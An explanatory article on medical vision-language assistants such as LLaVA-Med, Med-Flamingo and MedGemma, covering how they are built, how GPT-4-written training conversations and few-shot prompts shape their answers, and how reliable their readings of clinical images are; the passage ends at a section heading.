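# Medical Vision-Language Assistants: How They Are Prompted and How Reliable Their Answers About Clinical Images Are

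## What medical vision-language assistants are and how they produce an answer

A medical vision-language assistant is a chatbot that answers written questions about medical images. Researchers call this task medical visual question answering. The image may be an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a photograph of skin, a picture of the retina or a microscope slide of tissue. The assistant runs on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

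A user might give a medical vision-language assistant a chest X-ray and ask, "Is there fluid around the lungs?" Doctors call such fluid a pleural effusion. A large effusion whitens the lower part of the chest on the X-ray, while a small one may only blunt the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. A radiologist might ask the question to check a half-finished report. A junior doctor on a night shift might ask it because no radiologist will look at the film until morning. A patient who has downloaded the image from a hospital's website might ask it too, probably using the phrase "water on the lungs". The radiologist can catch a wrong answer, but the patient almost certainly can't.

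The fluid question is a closed question because it has a fixed set of answers, in this case yes and no. "What does this X-ray show?" is an open question, which needs a free-text answer. *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier systems usually treated medical questions as classification, choosing among answers that had occurred in their training data. A generative model writes out its answer to either kind of question. For a closed question, the developer can list the permitted answers in the prompt.

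### From pixels to words

The models in this field have three main parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

The image encoder divides the picture into square patches and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains and how it relates to the rest of the picture. LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, the 2023 models that set the field's main patterns, both use a version of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. A digital chest X-ray is often more than 2,000 pixels wide, so shrinking it to this size removes most of its fine detail, and the blunted corner of the lung that indicates a small effusion may cover only a few patches.

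Newer encoders accept larger images. MedGemma, a family of open medical models that Google began releasing in 2025, accepts images of 896 by 896 pixels. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) says many medical tasks worked reasonably well at 448 by 448, so resolution may matter less than one would guess. CT scans pose a different problem, because a scanner records thousands of density values and the encoder distinguishes only 256 levels per colour channel. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a workaround that assigns a different range of densities to each channel. Red covers the whole range from air to bone, green a narrower band for soft tissue, and blue a very narrow band in which fresh bleeding in the brain stands out.

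The connector then converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo differ mainly in the design of this connector.

Finally the language model writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Moor, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Med-Flamingo*, build their training on the standard formula for this process:

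$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x_{<\ell})$$

Here *y* is a text of *L* tokens and *x* represents the images. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text (*y*<sub>&lt;ℓ</sub>) and images (*x*<sub>&lt;ℓ</sub>) before it. When a model answers a question, the preceding text includes the question and any instructions. A setting called temperature controls how the program chooses each token. At temperature zero, which Google used when it tested MedGemma on medical benchmarks, the program always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, with more probable tokens picked more often, so the same question about the same X-ray can get different answers.

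The formula does not require the answer to depend on the image. Suppose the answer to the fluid question begins "There is". The question already makes it very likely that "pleural effusion" will follow, so the image only has to determine whether "a" or "no" comes in between. If the image vectors carry little information about that, the probabilities depend on what the text makes likely, such as how often effusions appear in the training reports or how the user phrased the question, and the answer reads just as fluently. Training minimises the sum of −log *p* over all the tokens, which gives a "no" that reverses a diagnosis no more weight than any other token.

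An early mistake also tends to lead to others. Once the model has written "a", everything it writes later depends partly on that token, and sentences about effusions commonly give a size and a side. The model may then report a "small left-sided pleural effusion" in a patient who has none. This is a hallucination, a statement in the answer that the image or medical fact does not support. Fluent wording is not evidence of visual grounding, which is the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows.

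Moor and colleagues illustrate Med-Flamingo with a case similar to the fluid question. A 32-year-old man has fallen seven feet onto a wooden post. His pulse is 135, his blood pressure is 80/40, and his chest X-ray shows blood around the left lung. OpenFlamingo, the general-purpose model on which Med-Flamingo is based, gave the correct side but diagnosed a pneumothorax, which is air around the lung. Med-Flamingo correctly diagnosed a haemothorax, which is blood around the lung. Both answers are equally fluent. The case history alone makes either diagnosis plausible, so even the correct answer doesn't prove that the model based it on the X-ray.

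### Two ways to connect an image to a language model

LLaVA-Med uses a linear projection, about the simplest connector possible. It multiplies each patch vector *z* by a single matrix *W* to produce a vector *Wz* of the same length as the language model's word vectors. It then inserts these image vectors into the text sequence, and the language model processes them the same way it processes text. Each new token can draw on any of the image vectors.

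Li and colleagues started from LLaVA, a general-purpose visual chatbot whose language model has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and belongs to Meta's LLaMA family. They adapted it by fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on narrower data. In the first stage, they trained it on 600,000 biomedical figures to reproduce their captions, changing only the matrix *W*. In the second stage, they also updated the language model, using conversations that GPT-4 had written from captions. This second stage was instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good responses. The two stages took about 15 hours in total on eight graphics processors.

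The second stage was essential. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers to 193 questions on a scale where GPT-4's own reference answers score 100. The original LLaVA scored 36.1. The score fell to 23.3 after the caption stage alone and rose to 50.2 after both stages. Captioning practice had linked images to medical vocabulary but made the model worse at answering questions. In 2024 Microsoft released LLaVA-Med v1.5, which replaced the LLaMA-based language model with Mistral-7B, an open model of similar size.

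Med-Flamingo keeps image vectors out of the text sequence. It follows Flamingo, a 2022 design from DeepMind. A component called a resampler first condenses the patch vectors of each image into a small fixed number, 64 in the original Flamingo. Extra layers, inserted between the existing layers of the language model, then let the text draw on those vectors. In simplified form each of these gated cross-attention layers computes

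$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\, A(h, v)$$

where *h* is the language model's internal state at some point in the text, *v* is the set of condensed image vectors, and *A* is what the layer extracts from the image for that point. The number α is the gate. It starts at zero, and since tanh(0) = 0, the model at first behaves exactly like the language model without any image. Training opens the gate as far as the image helps to predict the text. A gate that stays nearly shut leaves a fluent language model that scarcely uses the picture.

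This arrangement allows a prompt to place several images between passages of text. A marker in the text shows where each image belongs, and in the Flamingo design each token attends directly only to the most recent image before it. A prompt can therefore present one X-ray with its question and answer, then another, and then the X-ray the user is asking about. Moor and colleagues mention that earlier medical models, most of which had been trained on single images paired with text, had difficulty with image information leaking from one example to the next.

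Med-Flamingo has 8.3 billion parameters. About seven billion belong to the LLaMA-7B language model and the CLIP encoder, which Moor and colleagues left unchanged. They trained the other 1.3 billion, in the resampler and the cross-attention layers, for just under a week on eight GPUs. The training material included 4,721 medical textbooks, with the pictures kept in their original places in the text.

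The projection is simpler, but every image vector takes up a position in the context window, the limited amount of input a model can process at once. MedGemma also places its images in the text sequence, at 256 positions each. MedGemma 1.5 accepts up to 85 slices of a CT scan, which take up 21,760 positions. Google set that cap so that the scan and its report would fit within about 32,000 positions during training. Larger context windows have made this less of a constraint. MedGemma's language model can handle 128,000 tokens, with images anywhere among the text, so a prompt with several worked examples no longer needs Flamingo's special layers.

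Neither the LLaVA-Med team nor the Med-Flamingo team retrained the image encoder on medical images, which may be a weakness. If an encoder built for web photographs produces nearly the same vectors for a clear lung and for one with a little fluid beneath it, the language model has little information to distinguish them, however much medical knowledge it has learned. Google, by contrast, fine-tuned the encoder for the first MedGemma on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them showing small patches of microscope slides.

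### The text around the image

A prompt is all the text a model receives with the image, including instructions that the user does not see. These hidden instructions often begin with a system prompt, which whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. For instance, when Google compared general-purpose models with MedGemma, it gave them system prompts such as "You are a helpful radiology assistant" because it had found that such a line could raise their scores. A chat template, a fixed pattern of markers, combines the system prompt, the image and the user's text into one input.

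A zero-shot prompt gives the model the X-ray and the question about fluid, with no solved examples. A few-shot prompt first shows some other X-rays, each with a question and its correct answer. Unlike fine-tuning, these examples don't change the model's parameters, and they affect its answers only while they remain in the prompt. Li and colleagues designed LLaVA-Med to follow plain instructions, while Moor and colleagues designed Med-Flamingo to pick up a task from examples. People prompt today's models in both ways.

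In the formula, all of this text belongs to *y*<sub>&lt;ℓ</sub>. The system prompt, the examples, the patient's history and the user's wording can each shift the probability of "a" relative to "no", whatever the X-ray shows.

### From 2023 to MedGemma 2

LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo were research models. As of late 2026, most assistants in use are either specialised open models or general frontier models. Anyone can download a specialised open model such as MedGemma, so a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. General frontier models, the large all-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also accept medical images, and a patient with a question about an X-ray is more likely to use one of these.

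Google released the first MedGemma models in May 2025. One had four billion parameters and read both images and text, and the other had 27 billion and read only text. In *MedGemma*, Golden and Pilgrim (2025) announced more multimodal models that July, and the collection came to include a 27-billion-parameter model that reads images. MedGemma 1.5 followed in January 2026. In *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, Golden and Mahvar (2026) described it as an update with better support for medical imaging. It can read whole CT and MRI scans, compare X-rays from different dates and draw a box around a finding.

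A small model with specialised medical training can beat a general model on one task and trail it on another. In Google's own tests, MedGemma 1.5, which has four billion parameters, graded diabetic eye disease correctly in 76.8% of cases, against 63.4% for the general model Gemini 3 Pro. On a set of hard medical exam questions, some with images, MedGemma scored 26.4% and Gemini 74.4%. The eye result somewhat overstates MedGemma's advantage, because Google had trained it on pictures from the same collection. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays that Google had kept out of the first MedGemma's training, gives a fairer comparison. Across the five conditions tested there, including pleural effusion, the models' average F1 scores were close and neither was high, at 48.2 for MedGemma 1.5 and 51.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when a model misses findings and when it reports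 findings that aren't there.

The current version is MedGemma 2, which Mohta and Golden (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing MedGemma 2* as Google's most advanced open model for healthcare. It builds on Gemma 4, Google's general open model, and comes in two sizes. The larger, for hospital servers, has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token (Faisal, 2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*). The smaller, E4B, can run offline on a phone. The training data include chest X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, tissue slides, retinal images, electrocardiograms and surgical video, according to Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026, *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行*).

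MedGemma 2's main new feature is tool calling. It can write a query to fetch a patient's earlier results from the hospital's records, or write code to compute a clinical score, and then use the result to continue. The published gains that 自由時報 reports are in this kind of tool use. On MedAgentBench, which tests multi-step work with patient records, the larger model completed 86.3% of tasks, compared with 81.3% for the Gemma 4 model of the same class. This benchmark does not measure how well the model reads X-rays. Google describes MedGemma 2 as a foundation for developers to adapt and validate, and warns against basing diagnosis or treatment directly on its output. Faisal notes that Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed version that fits on a phone.

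## The prompts that wrote LLaVA-Med's training conversations

In one exchange that Li and colleagues published, a user shows LLaVA-Med a CT scan of the abdomen and asks what is abnormal. The answer describes a large mass on the left side of the pelvis, which could be a tumour, a cyst or another growth, and adds that further tests would be needed to find the exact cause. Much of this recognisable manner of answering comes from a prompt that the developers sent to GPT-4 to generate the conversations from which LLaVA-Med learned to chat. Users never see this prompt, and it is not used when the finished model answers questions.

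Li and colleagues built the conversations from PMC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned figures from research articles in PubMed Central, a free online archive. They kept only single-panel figures and sampled 60,000 of them: chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope images of tissue, and photographs of organs and specimens. The GPT-4 they used could read only text, so it worked from the captions. Some captions were too short to fill a conversation, so for one version of the data the team added sentences from the article that mentioned the figure. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers as if it could see the image.

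### The instructions to GPT-4

In the system prompt, Li and colleagues described GPT-4 as an assistant specialised in biomedical topics, explained what text it would receive, and told it that it had no access to the image. They then gave it five rules.

First, GPT-4 had to avoid specific facts, terms, abbreviations, dates, numbers and names, because these could reveal that the conversation was based on text. It was to concentrate instead on visual aspects "that can be inferred without the text information". GPT-4 could not follow this literally because it had only the text, so it had to guess which parts of a caption a viewer could have seen in the picture. Given a caption about a 65-year-old man with a pleural effusion three weeks after surgery, it should keep the effusion and drop the man's age and the timing of the surgery.

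Under the second rule, GPT-4 could not use words such as "mentioned", "caption" or "context", and had to refer to the information as being "in the image". It therefore presented anything it took from the caption as if it came from the image.

The prompt also required diverse questions covering a range of visual aspects, with at least two or three rounds of question and answer in each conversation. The multiple rounds gave LLaVA-Med practice with follow-up questions, which captions alone can't provide.

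The last rule required GPT-4 to answer responsibly, avoid overconfidence, give no medical advice or diagnostic information, and encourage the user to consult a healthcare professional. The ban on diagnostic information is hard to reconcile with the source material, because captions of medical figures often state the diagnosis.

### A lung lesion that GPT-4 never saw

Li and colleagues printed one of the resulting conversations in full. It discusses a chest CT scan from a 2006 report by Roger Kevin Pringle and Lawrence Wyatt on two patients with spine pain. The scan's caption describes a large cavitating lesion (an abnormal growth with a hollow inside) in the upper lobe of the right lung. According to the caption, this was the patient's primary malignant lesion, involved the lining of the lung, and had probably spread into the chest wall. A sentence in the report places it in the posterior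 (rear) part of the lobe.

In GPT-4's conversation, the user first asks where the lesion is. The assistant places it in the posterior aspect of the right upper lobe. The word "posterior" must have come from the article, because it isn't in the caption. The user then asks whether the lesion extends into the chest wall, and the assistant replies that the CT scan suggests it likely does, repeating the caption's statement and its hedge.

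Finally, the user wants to know more about the lesion. The assistant explains from general knowledge that a cavity can form when tissue dies, and that infections, autoimmune diseases and cancers can produce one. It then calls this lesion "suggestive of a malignant (cancerous) growth" and adds that a biopsy would be needed to confirm this.

That reply contains diagnostic information, which the prompt had forbidden. GPT-4 took the diagnosis from a caption whose author already knew that the lesion was malignant, and presented it as a reading of the scan. A radiologist looking at the scan might also suspect cancer, so the statement isn't necessarily wrong. The remark about a biopsy makes the answer sound more cautious but doesn't remove the diagnosis.

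### What a model may learn from such answers

The LLaVA-Med team did not measure how answers like these affect a model, so this part of the argument is inference. LLaVA-Med was trained to reproduce GPT-4's answer from the CT scan and the user's question, without the caption. If the image vectors contain the relevant information, the model can learn to use it. The rear of a lobe is visible on a CT slice, for example, so LLaVA-Med may have learned to connect the word "posterior" with what the image shows. If the vectors don't contain the information, the model learns to guess likely details and describe them as if they were in the image.

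In *Biomedical Visual Instruction Tuning with Clinician Preference Alignment*, Cui, Mao and colleagues reproduced a clearer case from LLaVA-Med's data. The chest X-ray was taken after doctors had diagnosed pneumocystis pneumonia, a fungal infection, and its caption describes hazy areas, known as ground-glass opacity, in both lungs. In GPT-4's conversation, the assistant reports the haze as "indicating the presence of pneumocystis pneumonia". Many lung diseases cause such haze, so a model trained on this answer is trained to name one infection from an appearance that can't identify it.

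The data probably also contain too few negative answers. GPT-4 had to write questions that the caption could answer, and captions mostly describe what a figure shows, so few of the questions are likely to be about a finding that isn't there. On LLaVA-Med's GitHub page, Li and colleagues warn that the source papers may contain disproportionately many positive findings and extreme cases. A model trained on these conversations may have seen many more examples of confirming an effusion than of ruling one out.

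One of LLaVA-Med's published chats fits this pattern. The image is a chest X-ray of a patient on a ventilator, and the caption mentions one device, the breathing tube. When the user asked about implanted devices, LLaVA-Med replied that there appeared to be several and that they might include breathing tubes, central venous catheters and pulmonary artery catheters. Patients in intensive care often have these. Li and colleagues presented the answer as precise. The caption may have left some devices out, so we can't tell from this example whether LLaVA-Med found them on the X-ray or guessed.

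The developers tried to prevent some of these problems. They gave GPT-4 a few-shot prompt with example conversations that they had selected and edited by hand. In one example that Li and colleagues published, the figure is a chest X-ray showing an enlarged heart and a right-sided pleural effusion. The user asks whether "the CT image" shows an enlarged heart. The assistant points out that the image appears to be an X-ray and then answers the question, so GPT-4 had an example of how to correct a mistaken user.

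The same example also handles outside information well. The article reported that the patient's breathing had worsened until he needed a ventilator on his 14th day in hospital, which the X-ray could not show. In the conversation, the user supplies this information and the assistant thanks them. If GPT-4 had followed that example consistently, the user would also have supplied the diagnosis of pneumocystis pneumonia.

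LLaVA-Med's early training data contained many hallucinated examples. The team built a growing list of words typical of them and removed conversations that matched. They thought some poor examples probably remained. A keyword filter can catch only suspicious phrasing because it doesn't compare an answer with the image. The developers also acknowledged that LLaVA-Med still hallucinated and reasoned weakly, and they urged users to double-check its responses and treat them as preliminary. The licence prohibits using models trained on the data for clinical care.

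### Two stages of training

For the caption stage, which came before the conversations, Li and colleagues paired each of the 600,000 figures with one request and used the original caption as the correct answer. If the caption had fewer than 30 words, as a quarter of those in PMC-15M do, they drew the request from a list of 11 ways to ask for a brief description, such as "Describe the image concisely." For longer captions, they used a list of 16 requests for a detailed description.

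For the second stage the team prepared three versions of the conversations to see what mattered. The 10K version has 10,000 samples and the 60K version 60,000, both written from captions alone. For the third version, 60K-IM, GPT-4 also received the article sentences. (IM stands for inline mentions.)

The team compared the resulting models on 193 questions about 50 images that had not appeared in training. GPT-4 wrote 143 of them the same way as the training conversations, and the other 50 asked for a detailed description. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a reference answer from the caption and the article sentences. It then graded both the reference and the model's answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The reported score is the model's grade as a percentage of the reference's grade, so a model graded 4 against a reference graded 8 scores 50.

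| Model | Conversation questions (143) | Description questions (50) | All questions (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, before medical training | 39.4 | 26.2 | 36.1 |
| After the caption stage only | 22.6 | 25.2 | 23.3 |
| Both stages, 10K | 42.4 | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Both stages, 60K | 53.7 | 36.9 | 49.4 |
| Both stages, 60K with article sentences | 55.1 | 36.4 | 50.2 |

Using six times as many conversations raised the score by 9.5 points. Adding the article sentences raised it by only 0.8 more, and the scores on chest X-rays and CT scans fell slightly. With 193 questions, a difference that small could easily be chance.

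GPT-4 also graded the answers without seeing the images. The scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-4's interpretation of the caption, which Li and colleagues treat as ground truth. An answer that calls the lung lesion malignant would earn credit because it matches the caption, whether or not the model could tell from the scan.

Another problem is that language models tend to favour their own style of writing when they act as judges. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the ranking should hold even if the scores are biased, because they compared every model with the same GPT-4 answers. This defence is reasonable for the comparison between 10K and 60K, since both versions were trained on conversations that GPT-4 wrote under the same prompt. It is weaker for the comparison with LLaVA, which was not trained on those conversations but was tested on material produced largely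 by the same method.

### Why the caption stage made the model worse

After the caption stage, LLaVA-Med's score on conversation questions fell from 39.4 to 22.6, while its score on description questions hardly changed. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that training on 600,000 exchanges that all asked for a description may have made the model lose its ability to follow other kinds of instruction. On closed questions from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions written by clinicians, accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 12.5%. Most of those questions need a yes or no, so random guessing would have scored much higher. LLaVA-Med probably did so badly because it had stopped answering yes or no at all.

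It is a little puzzling that this could happen, because the caption stage changed only the matrix *W*, not the language model. A plausible explanation is that training shaped *W* to produce image vectors that work like a request for a caption. If these vectors make caption-like text probable enough, the user's question has little influence on the answer.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In a variant of the caption stage that also trained the language model, the team left out the requests for a description and used only the images and captions. The model's average benchmark score after both stages rose from 39.5 to 41.0. The team concluded that developers who start from LLaVA can skip the caption stage, but that it remains critical when first connecting an image encoder to a language model.

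Medical training still damages instruction following in some recent models. *ClinFusion* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models keep to a prescribed answer format in medical tasks. The two Lingshu models, which other developers adapted from the general-purpose Qwen models, did so in 80.4% and 82.6% of responses, substantially less often than Qwen. MedGemma 1.5 did so in 27.4%. The damage is avoidable, because the two ClinFusion models, also built on Qwen, scored above 98%.

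### How later projects changed the recipe

An obvious improvement is to give the image to the model that writes the conversations. In *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and produced 1.3 million question-answer pairs.

They illustrated the difference with a figure showing three CT slices of a patient's head after a haemorrhage had cleared. Given only the caption, GPT-4 described the three slices as one and wrote about the success of the treatment. Given only the image, GPT-4V reported contrast dye in two of the slices, although the patient had received none. Given both, GPT-4V described the three slices separately and identified the type of scan correctly. Three medical experts who rated descriptions of 90 figures also found that GPT-4V was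 less accurate without captions.

Chen and colleagues then trained the same model on 60,000 descriptions of each kind. Its average score over four benchmarks was 51.0 without any medical data, 51.4 with GPT-4V's image-only descriptions, 53.3 with GPT-4's text-only descriptions and 54.2 with descriptions based on both. Adding the image to the text therefore raised the score by slightly less than one point. Training on the full HuatuoGPT-Vision data gave a score of 62.7, compared with 55.6 for LLaVA-Med's data, but the HuatuoGPT-Vision data contained about 11 times as many conversational examples, which may explain much of the gap.

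Cui and colleagues also used GPT-4V. Three clinicians chose between pairs of candidate answers, and their choices served as examples in the prompt. Cui and colleagues then trained a separate model on these choices and GPT-4V's own ratings to pick the best conversations. On LLaVA-Med's 193 questions, this time with GPT-4V as judge, their assistant scored 68.6 and LLaVA-Med scored 57.9. A version made without the clinicians' choices scored 64.2, so more than half of the gain came from other changes.

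GPT-4V still relied on the text when it could see the image. In its conversation about the pneumocystis X-ray, the assistant still names the infection and refers to blood test results "provided in the text". LLaVA-Med's prompt had banned such wording, which makes the reliance harder to notice but doesn't remove it.

Projects from 2025 put more work into cleaning and checking data. Captions that cover several panels can cause errors, as in the head CT example. The pipeline in *Advancing Medical Representation Learning Through High-Quality Data* (2025) uses GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to split such captions so that each panel keeps only its own text. When a caption can't be divided reliably, every panel keeps the full caption.

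Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallTune*, addressed the shortage of negative answers. They gave GPT-4o more than 100,000 captioned images from the LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision data. About half of the million question-answer pairs it wrote rest on a false premise, such as a tumour that isn't there, and the assistant has to correct the user. GPT-4o then checked every conversation against the caption alone, which removed 7.3% of the pairs. The method still depends heavily on captions. In one example, the assistant denies that a wall of the heart has ruptured, and GPT-4o's recorded reason refers to what the caption leaves out. Captions can omit things that an image shows, so some of these corrections may be wrong. People reviewed only the test set, which covers 200 images.

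Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs*, used one model to write multiple-choice questions and a second to check them. Both received the image, the caption and the article's sentences about the figure. The checker rejected questions for faults such as having more than one correct option or not matching the image. It then scored the remaining questions on finer points, such as whether the wrong options were plausible. Of 23,788 figures, 13,087 yielded an acceptable question.

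These questions still could not use the words "caption" or "context", but now partly because each question had to make sense to someone who had only the image. The model that wrote them also had to ask about specific visual features, which GPT-4 could not have done for LLaVA-Med.

Huang and colleagues tested each change by training two general-purpose models on 5,000 questions of each kind and averaging their accuracy over six benchmarks. The larger model, with seven billion parameters, had an accuracy of 53.5% before training and 54.4% after training on questions written from text alone. Its accuracy rose to 55.2% when the model writing the questions was also given the image, to 57.3% with the detailed rules, and 57.6% with the checker. For the smaller model, the image added a similar 0.6 points and the rules added nothing.

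In both this experiment and Chen and colleagues', letting the writing model see the image improved accuracy by less than one point. Specialists' captions may already contain most of the information needed to answer the questions. These benchmarks may also do little to penalise a model for guessing what an image probably shows, in which case they would miss much of the harm that text-only conversations can do.

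## Prompting by example in Med-Flamingo

LLaVA-Med learned how to answer during training, from conversations that GPT-4 wrote. Med-Flamingo had no instruction tuning, so the user shows it how to answer by putting solved cases in the prompt, a method called in-context learning. Moor and colleagues hoped this method would help with rare cases, where doctors have too few images to fine-tune a model.

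### A prompt from start to finish

A Med-Flamingo prompt starts with an instruction, continues with solved examples and ends with the new image and question. For the question about fluid around the lungs, a prompt with three examples might look like this:

| Part | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | None | You are a helpful medical assistant. Answer the last question in the same way as the examples. |
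| Example | X-ray with fluid on the right | Question: Is there fluid around the lungs? Answer: Yes, on the right. |
| Example | X-ray with clear lungs | Question: Is there fluid around the lungs? Answer: No. |
| Example | X-ray with a large heart | Question: Is the heart enlarged? Answer: Yes. |
| New case | The user's X-ray | Question: Is there fluid around the lungs? Answer: |

Besides the image markers, the prompt has a marker at the end of each example. The prompt stops after the last "Answer:", so the most probable continuation is an answer, and the examples make a short answer likely.

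The instruction doesn't have to come first. In *Rad-Flamingo*, Akhter, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) used five examples to prompt Med-Flamingo to write chest X-ray reports that include an explanation for the patient. They put the instruction at the end, with the new X-ray. It also begins "You are a helpful medical assistant", then lists the material in the examples and asks for the same kinds of text about the new image.

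The example images can influence the new answer only indirectly, because the answer's tokens attend directly only to the most recent image, the user's X-ray. The model can attend to the text of the examples, and its internal states for that text contain some of what the cross-attention layers extracted from the example images. However, the model could learn from the words "Yes, on the right" that answers should be short and give a side, without using the example X-ray that accompanies them.

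Akhter and colleagues removed the example images but kept the text to test how much the images contributed. RadGraph F1, which compares the findings in a generated report with those in the real one, fell from 0.285 to 0.273 on one collection of chest X-rays and from 0.312 to 0.303 on another. They interpret the drop as support for including the images, but Med-Flamingo did nearly as well without them.

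### What the textbooks add

Moor and colleagues converted their 4,721 textbooks from PDF to HTML, removed the formatting and put an image marker wherever a picture had been. After filtering out duplicates and unsuitable content, they cut the books into segments containing between one and ten images each. The result has about 800,000 images and 584 million tokens. They also trained Med-Flamingo on 1.3 million separate image-caption pairs from PubMed Central. Training minimised a combined loss:

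$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_p}[S(x,y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}[S(x,y)]$$

*D*<sub>p</sub> is the set of caption pairs, *D*<sub>i</sub> is the set of textbook segments, and *S* is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of a text. The team set λ to 1, which gives the two averages equal weight.

An image-caption pair trains a model only to describe a single picture. In a textbook segment, the passage about the fourth picture follows three other pictures and their text, which the model can often use to predict the passage better. For example, if the text under each of three photographs in a dermatology chapter names the disease and then the part of the body, the text under the fourth will probably do the same. A few-shot prompt has the same structure, with questions and answers in place of textbook prose.

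Some of this ability came from OpenFlamingo, the model Med-Flamingo started from, which had already been trained on general text interleaved with images. Med-Flamingo's further training used both textbooks and captions, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of one from that of the other.

Models built for one image per input have not been trained to handle several, and their input format may not suit several images. MedVINT, an earlier medical model, puts the image information before all the text. If a user gave it four X-rays, nothing would show which X-ray belonged to which question, and fluid on an example X-ray could affect the answer about the new one. Moor and colleagues therefore tested MedVINT only without examples or after fine-tuning.

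### How to get a rationale

A user can also change the form of the answer through the examples. If each example contains a question, a rationale and then an answer, Med-Flamingo tends to write a rationale before its own answer. In a case published by Moor and colleagues, Med-Flamingo was asked what small white lesions in the aorta meant. It first identified the aorta as a circular shape in front of the spine, then described several small white lesions there and concluded that the aortic wall had calcified.

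When Akhter and colleagues removed the patient explanations from the examples but still instructed Med-Flamingo to include one, it didn't. This makes sense for a model that was trained to continue text in a likely way and had no instruction tuning. After five reports without an explanation, the likely continuation is another report without one.

Moor and colleagues warn that these rationales may not be robust, especially when the answer is wrong. Because the model writes the rationale before the answer, misplacing a lesion in the rationale can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer doesn't prove that the rationale is right. Akhter and colleagues note that such explanations justify the output but do not show how the model produced it.

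### The doctors' ratings

Moor and colleagues asked three doctors, one of them a board-certified radiologist, to rate answers for clinical usefulness from 0 to 10. An app showed them the image, the question and the correct answer, followed by the models' answers in random order and without the models' names.

The questions came from VQA-RAD, the pathology dataset PathVQA, and Visual USMLE. The team created Visual USMLE from 618 practice problems in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each problem has an image and a case history, and some include laboratory results. The team rewrote the multiple-choice problems as open questions, so a model had to supply the diagnosis or treatment itself.

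The few-shot prompts for VQA-RAD and PathVQA contained six examples, chosen at random from the training questions. Med-Flamingo used its own split of VQA-RAD because the official one let test material leak into the training set. The Visual USMLE prompts had four examples.

| Model and prompt | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | Visual USMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVINT, zero-shot | 4.63 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| MedVINT, fine-tuned | 2.87 | 1.23 | Not tested |
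| OpenFlamingo, zero-shot | 4.39 | 2.16 | 4.31 |
| OpenFlamingo, few-shot | 4.69 | 2.08 | 3.39 |
| Med-Flamingo, zero-shot | 3.82 | 1.72 | 4.18 |
| Med-Flamingo, few-shot | 5.61 | 1.81 | 4.33 |

Moor and colleagues' main claim is that Med-Flamingo improves doctors' ratings by up to 20%. This figure comes from VQA-RAD, where few-shot Med-Flamingo scored 5.61, 19.6% higher than the best other model's 4.69. They also report that few-shot Med-Flamingo had the best average rank, 1.67, after placing first on VQA-RAD, third on PathVQA and first on Visual USMLE. Zero-shot OpenFlamingo was second with an average rank of 2.33, having placed fourth, first and second on the same datasets.

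Average ranks don't show the size of each lead. On Visual USMLE, Med-Flamingo beat zero-shot OpenFlamingo by only 0.02 points. No model scored above 2.16 on PathVQA, and the team thinks this is because the training data included little pathology.

Adding examples raised Med-Flamingo's rating by 1.79 points on VQA-RAD, but by only 0.09 on PathVQA and 0.15 on Visual USMLE. The published ratings have no margins of error, so the two small gains could be due to chance. Without examples (zero-shot), Med-Flamingo surprisingly scored below OpenFlamingo on all three datasets, so medical training had not improved its zero-shot answers.

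Some of Med-Flamingo's gain on VQA-RAD may come from learning to answer briefly, since both Flamingo models began to match some reference answers word for word when given examples. But OpenFlamingo's rating rose by only 0.30 points, so brevity probably doesn't explain all of Med-Flamingo's gain. The examples may also have helped Med-Flamingo use medical knowledge that it didn't use when given only a question.

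### How examples can mislead

Examples made OpenFlamingo's answers to Visual USMLE worse, and its rating fell from 4.31 to 3.39. This may be partly because of how the team prepared the examples. Exam cases and their model answers are long, and even four of them would not fit in the context window, so the team had GPT-4 summarise the questions and answers used as examples. Moor and colleagues suspect that the models then wrote shorter answers too, which would explain why an automatic measure of similarity to the correct answers also fell. The doctors may also have found shorter answers less useful, although Med-Flamingo's rating didn't fall.

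Moor and colleagues also occasionally saw information from the examples leak into the final answer. In the prompt about fluid, the words "Yes, on the right" make the model more likely to write "on the right" again, even if the new X-ray shows fluid on the left. The user wants the model to copy the example's form but not its content, and the model has no separate channels for form and content. Flamingo's restriction on which image a token can attend to doesn't prevent this, because information can still leak through the text.

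### Whether newer models learn from examples

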